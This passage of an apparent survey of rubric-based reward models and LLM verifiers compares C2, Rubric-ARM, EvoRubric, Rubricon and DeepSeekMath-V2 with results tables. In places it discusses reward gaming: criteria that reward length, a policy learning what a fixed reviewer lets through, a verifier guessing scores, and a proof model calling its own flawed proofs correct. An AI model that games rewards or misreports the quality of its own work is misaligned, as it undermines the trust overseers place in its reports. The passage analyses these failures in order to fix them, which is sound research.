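| Trained, own rubrics | 70.8 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Trained, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 84.9 | 77.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| C2 | 77.2 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
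| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 89.1 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Trained, no rubric | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained, own rubrics | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Trained, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 |

C2 beats the rubric-free verifier by an average of 3.3 points for Tulu3 and 3.8 for Qwen3. The largest gain is Qwen3's 6.5 points on RM-Bench. Tulu3 gains only 0.7 points there, about as much as its results vary between training runs.

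The claim that C2 lets a small model match the accuracy it would get with a larger model's rubrics holds only for Qwen3, and even there C2 is ahead on two benchmarks and behind on the other two. With Tulu3, C2 is 12 points below the same verifier using rubrics from Qwen3-32B. Those rubrics raised Tulu3's JudgeBench score from 35.8% to 59.2%, a surprisingly large gain from a checklist on questions of knowledge, mathematics and code. The larger model was given both answers before it wrote the rubrics, so the rubrics may in effect have revealed which one was right. For a weak verifier, a better rubric generator appears to help far more than checking the rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara do not report results for C2's verifier with the larger model's rubrics.

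### Separating the check from the rest

The gain could come from either the generator or the check. Kawabata and Sugawara removed one component at a time and reported the results on three of the benchmarks, leaving out JudgeBench. Averaging the main results over the same three benchmarks gives scores for the missing combinations.

| Rubrics from | Verifier | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 61.4% | 79.6% |
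| Untrained generator | No check | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Trained generator | No check | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| Untrained generator | With check | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Trained generator | With check | 64.5% | 83.5% |

Switching to the C2 verifier adds 4.7 points for Tulu3 and 1.5 for Qwen3 when the rubrics come from an untrained generator. With the trained generator, it adds 1.8 and 2.3. For Tulu3, the benefits of the verifier and the trained generator partly overlap, since a better generator writes fewer bad rubrics for the verifier to reject. For Qwen3, each seems to make the other slightly more useful.

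In another variant, Kawabata and Sugawara trained both models on helpful rubrics alone, which gave the models no examples of rubrics to reject. Accuracy fell to 60.9% for Tulu3, below the verifier that uses no rubrics, and to 80.7% for Qwen3.

These comparisons probably overstate what the check itself contributes. The verifier without a check was never trained with rubrics, while C2's verifier was trained with thousands. Some of the difference could therefore come from learning to apply rubrics, or from better judgement in general. Separating these effects would require results from C2's verifier judging every case without a rubric, which Kawabata and Sugawara don't report.

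### Mixing good and bad rubrics

They also tested the check directly on the 300 examples from their preliminary work that had both a good and a bad rubric. They varied the ratio of good to bad rubrics from 9:1 to 1:9 and gave every verifier the same rubrics.

| | 9:1 | 1:9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, no check | 53% | 39% |
| Tulu3, C2 | 51% | 46% |
| Qwen3, no check | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3, C2 | 76% | 70% |

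Qwen3's accuracy drops by 21 points without the check and by only 6 with C2. This is the best evidence that the training works, but the check alone can't explain so large an improvement. If C2 training had not changed Qwen3's accuracy with a good rubric or with no rubric, even a perfect check would have reached only 73.3% at 9:1 and 62.4% at 1:9. The actual result at 1:9 is almost 8 points higher, so C2 must also have improved the verdicts. Rejecting rubrics and judging again also helped, and the gain grew as the share of bad rubrics rose.

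For Tulu3, the check lowered the score from 53% to 51% when most of the rubrics were good. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that a weaker model may reject useful rubrics. In their example, a user in Scotland asked whether it would be cheaper to heat one room with electricity or the whole house with gas. The rubric required a detailed comparison of the costs and efficiencies of both methods. The verifier wrongly rejected it for not mentioning efficiency and wrote similar criteria of its own. It then chose a one-sentence answer with no figures or reasoning over the detailed one that people had preferred.

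However, a difference of two points is only about six examples out of 300, and Tulu3's results are inconsistent. Its accuracies in the earlier experiment would predict about 57% for the unchecked verifier at 9:1, but it scored 53%. More seriously, Tulu3 is close to chance on these examples whichever method it uses. At 1:9, C2 clearly beats trusting every rubric, but its 46% is no better than the 50.3% that the original verifier achieved by ignoring rubrics.

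Kawabata and Sugawara don't report a hit rate or false-alarm rate for the check in the main text or appendix. Readers can't work out those rates from the accuracies, because training also changed the verifier's judgement. Without them, a developer can't tell whether C2's check is strict or lenient, and so can't predict whether it would help on a set of mostly good rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara could have calculated both rates by counting the labels in the mixed-rubric test.

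### Effects on trained policies, and the cost

A more accurate verifier should also produce a better policy. Kawabata and Sugawara took 20,000 new requests, had the base model write eight answers to each, and let a verifier choose between them in a tournament. They then trained the base model with DPO on the resulting pairs. Other models compared the trained policy's answers with a reference model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2.0 and for style on Arena-Hard.

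| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, before training | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Tulu3, pairs from the rubric-free verifier | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| Tulu3, pairs from C2 | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3, before training | 37.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3, pairs from the rubric-free verifier | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3, pairs from C2 | 40.9% | 74.6% |

C2 roughly doubles the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Tulu3, but the benefit is smaller for Qwen3. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute this difference to Qwen3's earlier training, which tends to make a model's answers more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing well among them.

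C2 also helps when it only selects among finished answers. Choosing among 16 answers from Qwen3, it picked a correct one on 47.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, compared with 44.4% for the rubric-free verifier. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 92.6% and 90.2%. In all of these experiments the verifier ranked existing answers. The policy never trained against C2 over many rounds, so the experiments don't show whether it would learn what C2 overlooks.

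C2 generates about 2.3 to 2.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the rubric-free verifier, and the time per example rises by about the same factor, from 1.6 to 3.6 seconds for Tulu3. A developer could instead use the extra computation to run the rubric-free verifier several times and take the majority verdict. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore compared the two verifiers using majority voting, with 2.5 votes for the rubric-free verifier for each of C2's. On RewardBench, C2 scored 2 to 3 points higher with Tulu3 and about 2 points higher with Qwen3, at every setting from 4 to 32 C2 votes. A rubric might also correct a bias that all the votes share, which voting can't do.

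Kawabata and Sugawara presented C2 at the ACL conference in July 2026. Their published code covers all four stages and needs only a file of requests, answer pairs and preferences, but no replication or extension of C2 appears to have been published by early December 2026. The results above come from one team, two models of similar size and one training dataset.

### Rubric-ARM, whose judge cannot refuse

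*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, the system most similar to C2. Rubric-ARM also trains a generator and a verifier from preferences, but it does not check the rubric before using it. The generator writes a rubric from the request alone, and the verifier then applies it to the two answers being compared. Both models start from Qwen3-8B and first learn to imitate example rubrics and verdicts.

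The two models then train in turns. First, the judge trains by GRPO while the generator stays fixed. The judge gets one reward for the correct verdict and another for a valid format, which includes a comment on every criterion. Next, the generator trains while the judge stays fixed, and a rubric gets a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the correct verdict with it and 0 if not. Xu and colleagues repeat this cycle three times, each time on new data.

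The judge goes first because its training signal is less noisy. Let *p* be the probability that the judge is right with a given rubric, and let *u* be the direction in which an update would move the model's parameters. With the rubric fixed, the variance of the judge's update is

*p*(1 − *p*)·‖*u*‖²

This noise comes only from the uncertainty of the verdict, and it shrinks as the judge improves. The noise in the generator's update has a similar term, plus a second that arises because different rubrics give different values of *p*. Xu and colleagues prove that the generator's updates are noisier overall early in training, assuming they are not much smaller than the judge's. Consistent with this, average accuracy across their benchmarks fell from 74.8% to 72.4% when the generator was trained first.

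That 74.8% compares with 70.1% for a similar system trained only by imitation and 58.9% for Qwen3-8B prompted without training. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward to train a policy, which Kawabata and Sugawara did not try with C2. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average across measures of instruction following and human preference from 46.8 to 55.4. The average was 52.3 when the reward came from a strong verifier that reasons without this training.

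Rubric-ARM's judge has no way to reject a rubric. Xu and colleagues prompt it to find the rubric's most important objective rule, the "Gatekeeper Criterion", and then to evaluate both answers on every criterion. Their main examples of objective rules are word limits and required formats. This works well if the rubric states the user's limit correctly. But if the generator misread the request about the swimming pool and required at least eight sentences, the judge would probably make that rule the gatekeeper because it is easy to check by counting, and the nine-sentence summary would win.

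The judge could still learn some resistance to bad criteria, because it is rewarded for reaching the correct verdict rather than for following the rubric. It can comment on a bad criterion and then give it little weight. But the reward does not train it to recognise bad criteria, and the system has no fallback if it does recognise one.

Other recent systems make the same choice. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternates training in a similar way but scores each answer separately, and its judge's reward also depends on recovering the human preference. The prompt in *CDRRM* (2026) is even stricter and states that the judge "MUST use the provided Rubric".

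### What happens without a way to refuse

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Rubric-ARM's judge with and without the rubrics from its own generator. The judge scored higher without them, at 62.0% against 60.8% on RewardBench 2 and 85.5% against 79.4% on RewardBench. They also gave the generator's rubrics to an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, and its scores on each part of the two benchmarks help explain why Xu and colleagues' results were so good.

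| Part of the benchmark | No rubric | Rubric-ARM's rubrics | Among Xu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 94.4% | 91.7% | Yes |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 64.6% | 72.9% | Yes |
| RewardBench: safety | 86.4% | 68.1% | No |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 84.1% | 81.6% | No |
| RewardBench 2: precise instructions | 30.0% | 39.4% | Yes |
| RewardBench 2: focus | 74.4% | 77.7% | Yes |
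| RewardBench 2: factuality | 52.2% | 47.7% | No |
| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 59.0% | 51.8% | No |
| RewardBench 2: safety | 69.6% | 41.1% | No |

The rubrics helped on three of the four parts that Xu and colleagues used and did harm on all five that they left out. Their choice of parts was reasonable because they designed Rubric-ARM for chat and instruction following. But a developer who used it more widely would have problems, especially on safety, where the better answer is often a refusal. A rubric written from a harmful request alone may well include a criterion that the response do everything the user wanted.

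*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern across three benchmarks of this kind. A judge without rubrics averaged 87.0, compared with 78.5 for self-written rubrics and 68.1 for Rubric-ARM. Rubrics from the paper's own method, which is designed to preserve the judge's overall impression, reached only 87.2.

A validity check seems well suited to this problem because the harm is concentrated in recognisable kinds of request. A warning in the prompt is apparently not enough. Yue and colleagues tried many wordings, including one that described the rubric as "merely an AI-generated reference", and misleading rubrics still got through. C2's prompt contains a much longer warning, but its verifier was also trained on thousands of labelled examples. Kawabata and Sugawara did not test this prompt on an untrained model, so it is unknown how much the training adds to the warning. No one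 has compared C2 and Rubric-ARM under the same conditions either. Scores from different papers are a poor substitute, since untrained Qwen3-8B scores 69.7% on RewardBench 2 in Kawabata and Sugawara's tests and 57.0% in those of Yue and colleagues.

### Deciding without reading the rubric

Both C2 and Rubric-ARM write a new rubric for every request. Yue and colleagues instead use one guide for each type of task, such as mathematics or safety. A strong model drafts several guides, and the system keeps the one that makes the judge most accurate on 100 labelled cases. Like C2, this method selects guidance by its measured effect on verdicts, but it does so once, in advance, using gold labels, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether the guidance is sound. On RewardBench 2, this raised Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 70.5%. However, the method has no way to detect when a guide that is right for most requests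 is wrong for an unusual one.

*RAR^2* (2026) replaces the verifier's opinion with a statistical test. During training, the judge marks every response in a group several times on each criterion. The system then compares the differences in marks between responses with the random variation that remains after averaging. If the differences are no larger than this noise, the criterion provides no reliable signal for training the policy, and the system drops it for the whole group. The system keeps the criterion if there is too little evidence to decide, and developers can also protect criteria they want to keep on principle.

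In the swimming-pool case, this test might remove a question about whether a summary is engaging, if the judge's answers varied as often for the same summary as they did between two different ones. The test needs no gold labels and no trained check, so it is easier to set up than C2. But it measures only whether a criterion gives consistent results. A criterion that rewards length would pass easily, because it separates long summaries from short ones every time.

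## Reviewing criteria before they reach the judge

C2 repeats its check for every pair of answers, and if a rubric fails, C2 throws out the whole rubric. A developer can instead review the criteria and remove or repair the bad ones before the judge uses the rubric. The reviewer then has to recognise a bad criterion without knowing what verdict it will lead to.

### Common faults in generated rubrics

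Kawabata and Sugawara examined 160 rubrics for RM-Bench examples. Untrained Qwen3-8B wrote half of them, and C2's trained generator wrote the other half. The annotator did not know which model had written each rubric. A rubric could have more than one fault.

| Fault | Untrained model | C2's generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 27 (33.8%) | 4 (5.0%) |
| Irrelevant criteria | 21 (26.3%) | 10 (12.5%) |
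| Missing key constraints | 17 (21.3%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| Over-constrained | 10 (12.5%) | 15 (18.8%) |
| Contradictory | 3 (3.8%) | 3 (3.8%) |
| No fault | 28 (35.0%) | 42 (52.5%) |

Training nearly eliminated ambiguous rubrics, which ask only abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?" The other faults fell less, from 51 to 36 in total, and over-constrained rubrics, which demand something the user never asked for, became more common. Five extra cases out of 80 could be chance, but Kawabata and Sugawara offer a plausible cause. Training favoured rubrics that separate the two answers, and inventing a requirement is an easy way to do that. Invented requirements are also more dangerous than vague questions, which rarely change a verdict. For example, asking whether the swimming-pool summary names every councillor who voted could easily make the two-sentence answer lose.

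*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of nine faults. Experts criticised 85 rubrics in four rounds and revised the list after each round, until new rubrics stopped revealing new faults. The examples below apply the nine faults to the swimming-pool summary.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is the summary engaging?" |
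| Ungrounded verification | "Are the repair costs correct?", with no figure to check against |
| Bundled requirements | "Is it accurate, complete and well written?" |
| Missing criteria | No question about the two-sentence limit |
| Rigid | "Does the first sentence name the mayor?" |
| Redundant | Two questions that both ask whether the summary is brief |
| Hackable | "Does it mention at least ten facts?" |
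| Misaligned | "Does it give enough background for a newcomer?" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for spelling and one for the two-sentence limit |

Subjective, ungrounded and bundled criteria make graders disagree. The other six faults can make graders measure the wrong thing even when they agree perfectly.

### Rejecting criteria by category

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) train one model both to answer questions and to write criteria for judging the answers. For each question, the model writes eight answers, looks for differences between them that the existing criteria miss, and proposes four sets of up to ten new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model then reviews every proposal. Guan and colleagues call this copy a meta-verifier, though it reviews criteria rather than critiques. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the answers on the criteria that pass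 this review.

The reviewer's prompt lists six grounds for rejection, and any one of them is enough. For writing and science questions, a criterion is invalid if it:

- conflicts with the request or invents a rigid constraint
- depends on taste
- rewards misinformation or unsafe content
- would suit any text at all
- duplicates an existing criterion
- rewards or punishes length when the user set no limit

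The last rule fits the swimming-pool case well. It would allow asking whether the summary has two sentences, because the user asked for two. The reviewer should reject a demand for at least eight sentences, which conflicts with the request. But the reviewer might well accept a question about whether the summary covers every point in the article, which favours long answers without mentioning length.

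Three annotators experienced with medical rubrics checked the criteria the system had stored for 20 medical questions. The table gives the share of the eight-billion-parameter version's criteria that they judged invalid after each pass through the training data.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reviewer | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without the reviewer | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

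Filtering may not explain the whole difference. The model's reward also depends partly on the share of its proposals that pass review, so the reviewer both removes bad criteria and trains the model to write better ones. Because the model keeps training against a fixed reviewer, it may be learning what the reviewer lets through. The rising error rate in the first row is a warning sign of this, though the final figure rests on only eight invalid criteria out of 157.

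The review also improved the trained model's answers. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark that supplied the training questions, the model scored 45.1 on held-out questions with the reviewer and 43.1 without it. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, it scored 53.8 with the reviewer and 47.8 without it. The model had scored 49.3 on LLMEval-Med before training, so training on unreviewed criteria lowered its score.

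The reviewer agreed with the human annotators on 78.5% of its decisions. Since few invalid criteria reached the store, many of the disagreements were probably over sound criteria that the reviewer rejected, although Guan and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. Rejecting sound criteria does little harm in this system, because the model proposes up to 40 criteria for each question and the store holds only ten.

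### Measuring a rubric from its wording

Diagnosing a single rubric is harder than filtering criteria when it is acceptable to reject some sound ones. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts and made eight damaged copies of each, every copy with a different known fault. None of the faults concerned weighting. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 damaged rubrics and the 60 originals and asked it to name the fault or answer that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It reported faults in 82% of the undamaged rubrics, and it failed to identify the fault in any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification.

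Aich and colleagues propose measuring the rubric instead. One of their measures is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975 for evaluating tests. A panel of *N* experts votes on whether each criterion is essential. If *n* of them vote yes, the ratio is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when no expert considers the criterion essential, to 1, when all of them do. In this study GPT-5.5 played all five experts, each with a different specialism. If all five considered the two-sentence limit essential, it would score 1, while a question about background for newcomers that only one considered essential would score −0.6. Other measures cover how much of the rubric concerns the core of the task, how well the criteria match its objectives, and how much they repeat one another.

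Using 17 such measures, a simple statistical classifier correctly identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Comparing this result with Claude's is unfair because the classifier used the change in each measure between the original rubric and the damaged copy, while Claude saw only one version. A developer with one doubtful rubric has no clean original for comparison, and would need to know what values are normal for rubrics of that type.

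Some of the measures can also reward bad rubrics. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, average relevance rose because each merged criterion related to more of the task. A generator trained to raise that average would learn to write questions with no clear yes-or-no answer.

A rubric's wording also reveals almost nothing about faulty weights. When Aich and colleagues shifted points from essential criteria to minor ones, 16 of the 17 measures did not change, so they compared the weights directly with the panel's votes. Of the 48 expert rubrics that allowed this comparison, 10 tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential. Since GPT-5.5 supplied the votes, this shows that the people who wrote the rubrics and a model disagreed about what matters, and the people may sometimes have been right.

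### Trying criteria on sample answers

A reviewer can learn more by applying a criterion than by reading it. Rubricon, which Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubricon*, needs no human labels for this. It collects five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and a judge marks every answer on each criterion three times. The criterion's edge is the difference in pass rates:

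*e*(*c*) = (pass rate among strong answers) − (pass rate among weak answers)

Suppose all five of the strong model's swimming-pool summaries have two sentences, but only one of the weak model's three does. A criterion about the two-sentence limit then has an edge of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. If one of the strong model's summaries and two of the weak model's cover every point in the article, a criterion that requires full coverage has an edge of 0.20 − 0.67 = −0.47.

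Rubricon uses these edges twice. It has GPT-5.1 write five draft rubrics and keeps the draft with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria, some from the rejected drafts and others from a search for requirements and flaws that the rubric misses. Finally, it removes every criterion with an edge below −0.10, along with any that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

In one example, a user asked whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend whose throat was swelling after they ate peanuts. Rubricon removed a criterion forbidding the answer to call such medicine adequate treatment, because a reply that gave no advice would pass. The rubric still had a criterion requiring the answer to say that such medicine is not enough, which only a useful reply can meet.

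Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank answers from eight models, then compared that ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks of professional, consumer and medical questions.

| Stage | Correlation with expert ranking | Criteria per rubric |
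|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| First round: after adding | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| First round: after pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round: after adding | 0.400 | 35.6 |
| Second round: after pruning | 0.428 | 32.3 |

The two pruning steps account for about two-thirds of the total gain, although they were partly correcting problems the additions had introduced. On the consumer questions, the first round of pruning lowered the correlation from 0.376 to 0.354, and only the second round brought a net improvement. Picking the best of five drafts had little effect, since the average draft already scored 0.359. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried having language models remove duplicate criteria. Depending on how they combined the models' answers, this either deleted criteria that were merely related or left the duplicates in place.

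The edge shows whether a criterion favours the stronger model, which is only a rough guide to whether it favours better answers. If the stronger model tended to write long summaries, a criterion that rewards length would have a positive edge and the two-sentence limit might have a negative one. Rubricon would then keep the bad criterion and delete the good one.

Even after two rounds, the rubrics fall well short of human ones. On *RubricBench*, the collection of deliberately hard pairs, the preferred answer scored higher with Rubricon's rubrics 59.8% of the time. This was the best result of the six methods Tkachenko and colleagues tried, but the next best reached 59.3%. The 59.8% figure also leaves out the nearly half of comparisons in which the two scores differed by 0.10 or less. Counting those as coin tosses would lower it to about 55%. With human rubrics, the judges in Zhang and colleagues'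 original experiment reached between 73.4% and 85.3%. The two studies used different judges and scoring methods, so the gap is only approximate, but it is probably too large for those differences to explain.

### Testing a rubric against known rankings

Experts can also supply the criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the investment company Vanguard for training a model that turns users' questions into search queries. For about 100 rewritten queries, experts grade from 0 to 2 how well the documents found answer the question, and explain their grades. Their explanations cover four points, which become the rubric's criteria: whether the query kept the user's meaning, kept names and numbers, became more specific, and was well formed. A judge model marks each criterion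 0, 1 or 2, and the rubric score is half the weighted average of the marks, with weights that come from the experts.

Before any training, Bansal and colleagues compare these scores with held-out expert grades. The rubric has to separate good queries from weak ones, such as plain copies of the question, and rank them in the experts' order. This tests the criteria and the judge together, so it can expose a sensible criterion that the judge misapplies, which a reviewer can't do by reading the criteria alone. Furuhashi and colleagues judged most of the harmful checklist items they sampled to be usable.

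The test would be more convincing with fresh queries, because the held-back grades come from the same sample as the explanations. Bansal and colleagues report search results up to 6.7% better than with a yes/no reward, but the new reward differed in several other ways, so that gain doesn't measure the value of the test. The method also depends on using one rubric for a whole task, whereas C2 writes a new one for every request, and nobody can collect 100 expert grades for each.

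*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gets around this limit by using known rankings to train the generator rather than to test each rubric. The generator is given a group of unranked answers and writes criteria for them. A verifier then applies the criteria to other answers to the same request, whose order is known, and the generator's reward is higher when the scores reproduce that order. The reward is also higher for criteria that split the unranked group. If a share *v* of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion contributes *v*(1 − *v*), which is zero when all the answers pass or all fail and highest when half pass.

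A weakness of rewarding splits is that swapping every yes and no would reverse the ranking without changing the reward. Yet accuracy over six benchmarks was 56.9% when the generator trained on splits alone, compared with 52.7% for rankings alone and 58.1% for both. Adding rankings may have helped so little because the generator's instructions already require it to word every criterion so that "yes" means a better answer.

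### Scoring a malformed criterion as failed

A system can also leave a malformed criterion in the rubric and have the verifier mark it as failed. The effect depends on how the system uses the scores. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and an answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The generator's instructions forbid any criterion that an answer could satisfy only in part, such as "The response explains the cause and gives a solution." If one still gets into a rubric of five equally weighted criteria and the verifier fails every answer on it, an answer that meets the other four scores 0.8, although it would have scored 1.0 under a sound rubric.

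A malformed criterion that every answer fails doesn't change the ranking. If the sound criteria have a total weight of *W* and the malformed one has weight *m*, every score is *W*/(*W* + *m*) times what it would have been without the malformed criterion. Standard GRPO cancels this factor because it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Tkachenko and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a factor of 0.8 would shrink their learning signal by a fifth. The same factor would do more harm in a system with a fixed pass mark of 0.9, because no answer could reach it.

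Inconsistent marking is the more serious problem. Suppose eight answers all meet the four sound criteria, and the verifier checks each answer separately. It notices that the fifth criterion is malformed when marking four of the answers, which score 0.8, but answers yes for the other four, which score 1.0. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and +1. The policy then learns as strongly from this inconsistency as it would from a real difference in quality. Deciding once, before any scoring, whether the criterion is acceptable would avoid the problem.

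### Early review compared with a check during the verdict

An early review can take a lot of computation, but a developer runs it only once per rubric. To choose among its five drafts, Rubricon tests about 103 criteria on eight answers three times each, nearly 2,500 one-word judgements in total. When Tkachenko and colleagues trained a model with these rubrics, each rubric scored up to 64 answers. C2 uses each rubric for a single pair, so checking during the verdict makes more sense there, because an early review like Rubricon's would take far more computation than the verdict itself.

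The two approaches also miss different faults. Whether the swimming-pool summary mentions the repair costs is a reasonable question, so an early reviewer would probably accept it as a criterion. Only someone who compares the two answers can see that it penalises the short summary for respecting the limit. But C2's verifier can label a rubric by whether it matches the verifier's own verdict. An early reviewer can't take that shortcut because it sees only the request and the criteria.

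Mistaken rejections also have different consequences. If an early reviewer deletes a sound criterion, it does so for every answer, so all the answers are still judged by the same remaining criteria. C2 discards the whole rubric when it wrongly rejects one, but only for a single pair of answers.

Both checks can be used, but the second has to allow for the first. If an early review cut the share of misleading rubrics from half to a fifth, the illustrative check from the earlier estimate for Qwen3 would lower accuracy slightly, from 69.6% to 69.3%, instead of raising it. A verifier that receives reviewed rubrics should therefore be slower to reject them.

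## Checking critiques for errors that are not there

A verifier is usually given its rubric but often writes the critique itself. A critique that describes an error that isn't there can cause harm even when the verifier's score is right, because a model that uses the critique to revise its answer may rewrite a correct step and leave the real error in place.

### The right score for the wrong reason

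Suppose someone tries to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* by rewriting it as *n*(*n* + 1) and showing that this gives 2, 6 and 12 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. The proof deserves no marks, because three cases don't prove the claim for every *n*. But a verifier could also give it no marks for the false reason that *n*(*n* + 1) does not equal *n*² + *n*. If the verifier's reward depends only on the score, it will be the same for either reason.

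Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this weakness in a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier writes a critique and then gives one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematical experts scored a set of proofs in the same way. At first, the verifier's reward was

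*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score), where *R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Here *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the experts'. The format term is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 if not. The reward does not depend on whether the critique is true. A verifier that guesses 0.5 for every proof also gets at least half the reward each time.

Guessing is easier still when the verifier only has to pick the better of two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs and found that about 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even for leading models. In one example, a judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The verdict was correct, but the human critic's reason for it was that the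 second account contained historical errors. The flawed critiques also include ones that quibble and miss the main fault, so not all of them invent errors.

Earlier, in 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code and saw that it also reported bugs that did not exist.

### Multiplying the reward by the quality of the critique

To catch invented errors, DeepSeekMath-V2 grades the verifier's critique as well as its score. Experts rated critiques from the first version of the verifier as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. Given the problem, the proof and the critique, the meta-verifier checks whether the proof does what the critique describes and whether each reported fault is real.

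The rating rules are simple. If every reported fault is unfounded, the critique gets 0, and if only some are, it gets 0.5. If all the faults are real, or the critique reports none, it gets 1. That drops to 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the faults. The rating becomes a third factor in the verifier's reward:

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta)

For the proof about *n*² + *n*, which the experts would score 0, the rewards would be as follows, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

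| Critique | Score given | *R*(score) | *R*(meta) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof covers only three cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *n*(*n* + 1) does not equal *n*² + *n* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these complaints | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The proof covers only three cases, a minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the old reward, the second critique would have earned full marks. In the last row, a critique that misses an obvious error oddly still gets a perfect rating from the meta-verifier, but the experts' score makes up for that during training.

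With the new reward, the average rating of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the ratings came from the trained meta-verifier and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Part of the gain could therefore come from critiques whose faults the meta-verifier overlooks. Shao and colleagues don't report how experts judged the new critiques, and a second model used to check the meta-verifier would itself need checking. The average presumably also includes critiques that report no faults, which pass almost automatically. If so, invented faults were more common among fault-finding critiques than a rating of 0.85 suggests.

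Shao and colleagues use the same product to train the proof-writing model to criticise its own work. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. The new reward weights the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-critique at 0.24, and the self-critique counts only if its score is accurate and the faults it reports are real. A proof that scores zero therefore earns 0.24 if the self-critique is accurate, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

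### Whether better reasons lead to better verdicts

In DeepSeekMath-V2, meta-verification left the accuracy of the scores unchanged. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a small improvement with a different kind of meta-verifier. Experts marked every error in 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critique with the experts' analysis. This is much easier than judging a critique unaided, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

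GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs. Its score fell to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had incomplete or wrong reasons. The average drop across 11 models was 12.3 points. Scores on valid proofs barely changed, since accepting a valid proof needs little explanation.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, adding one ingredient at a time. The results below are for verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

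| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
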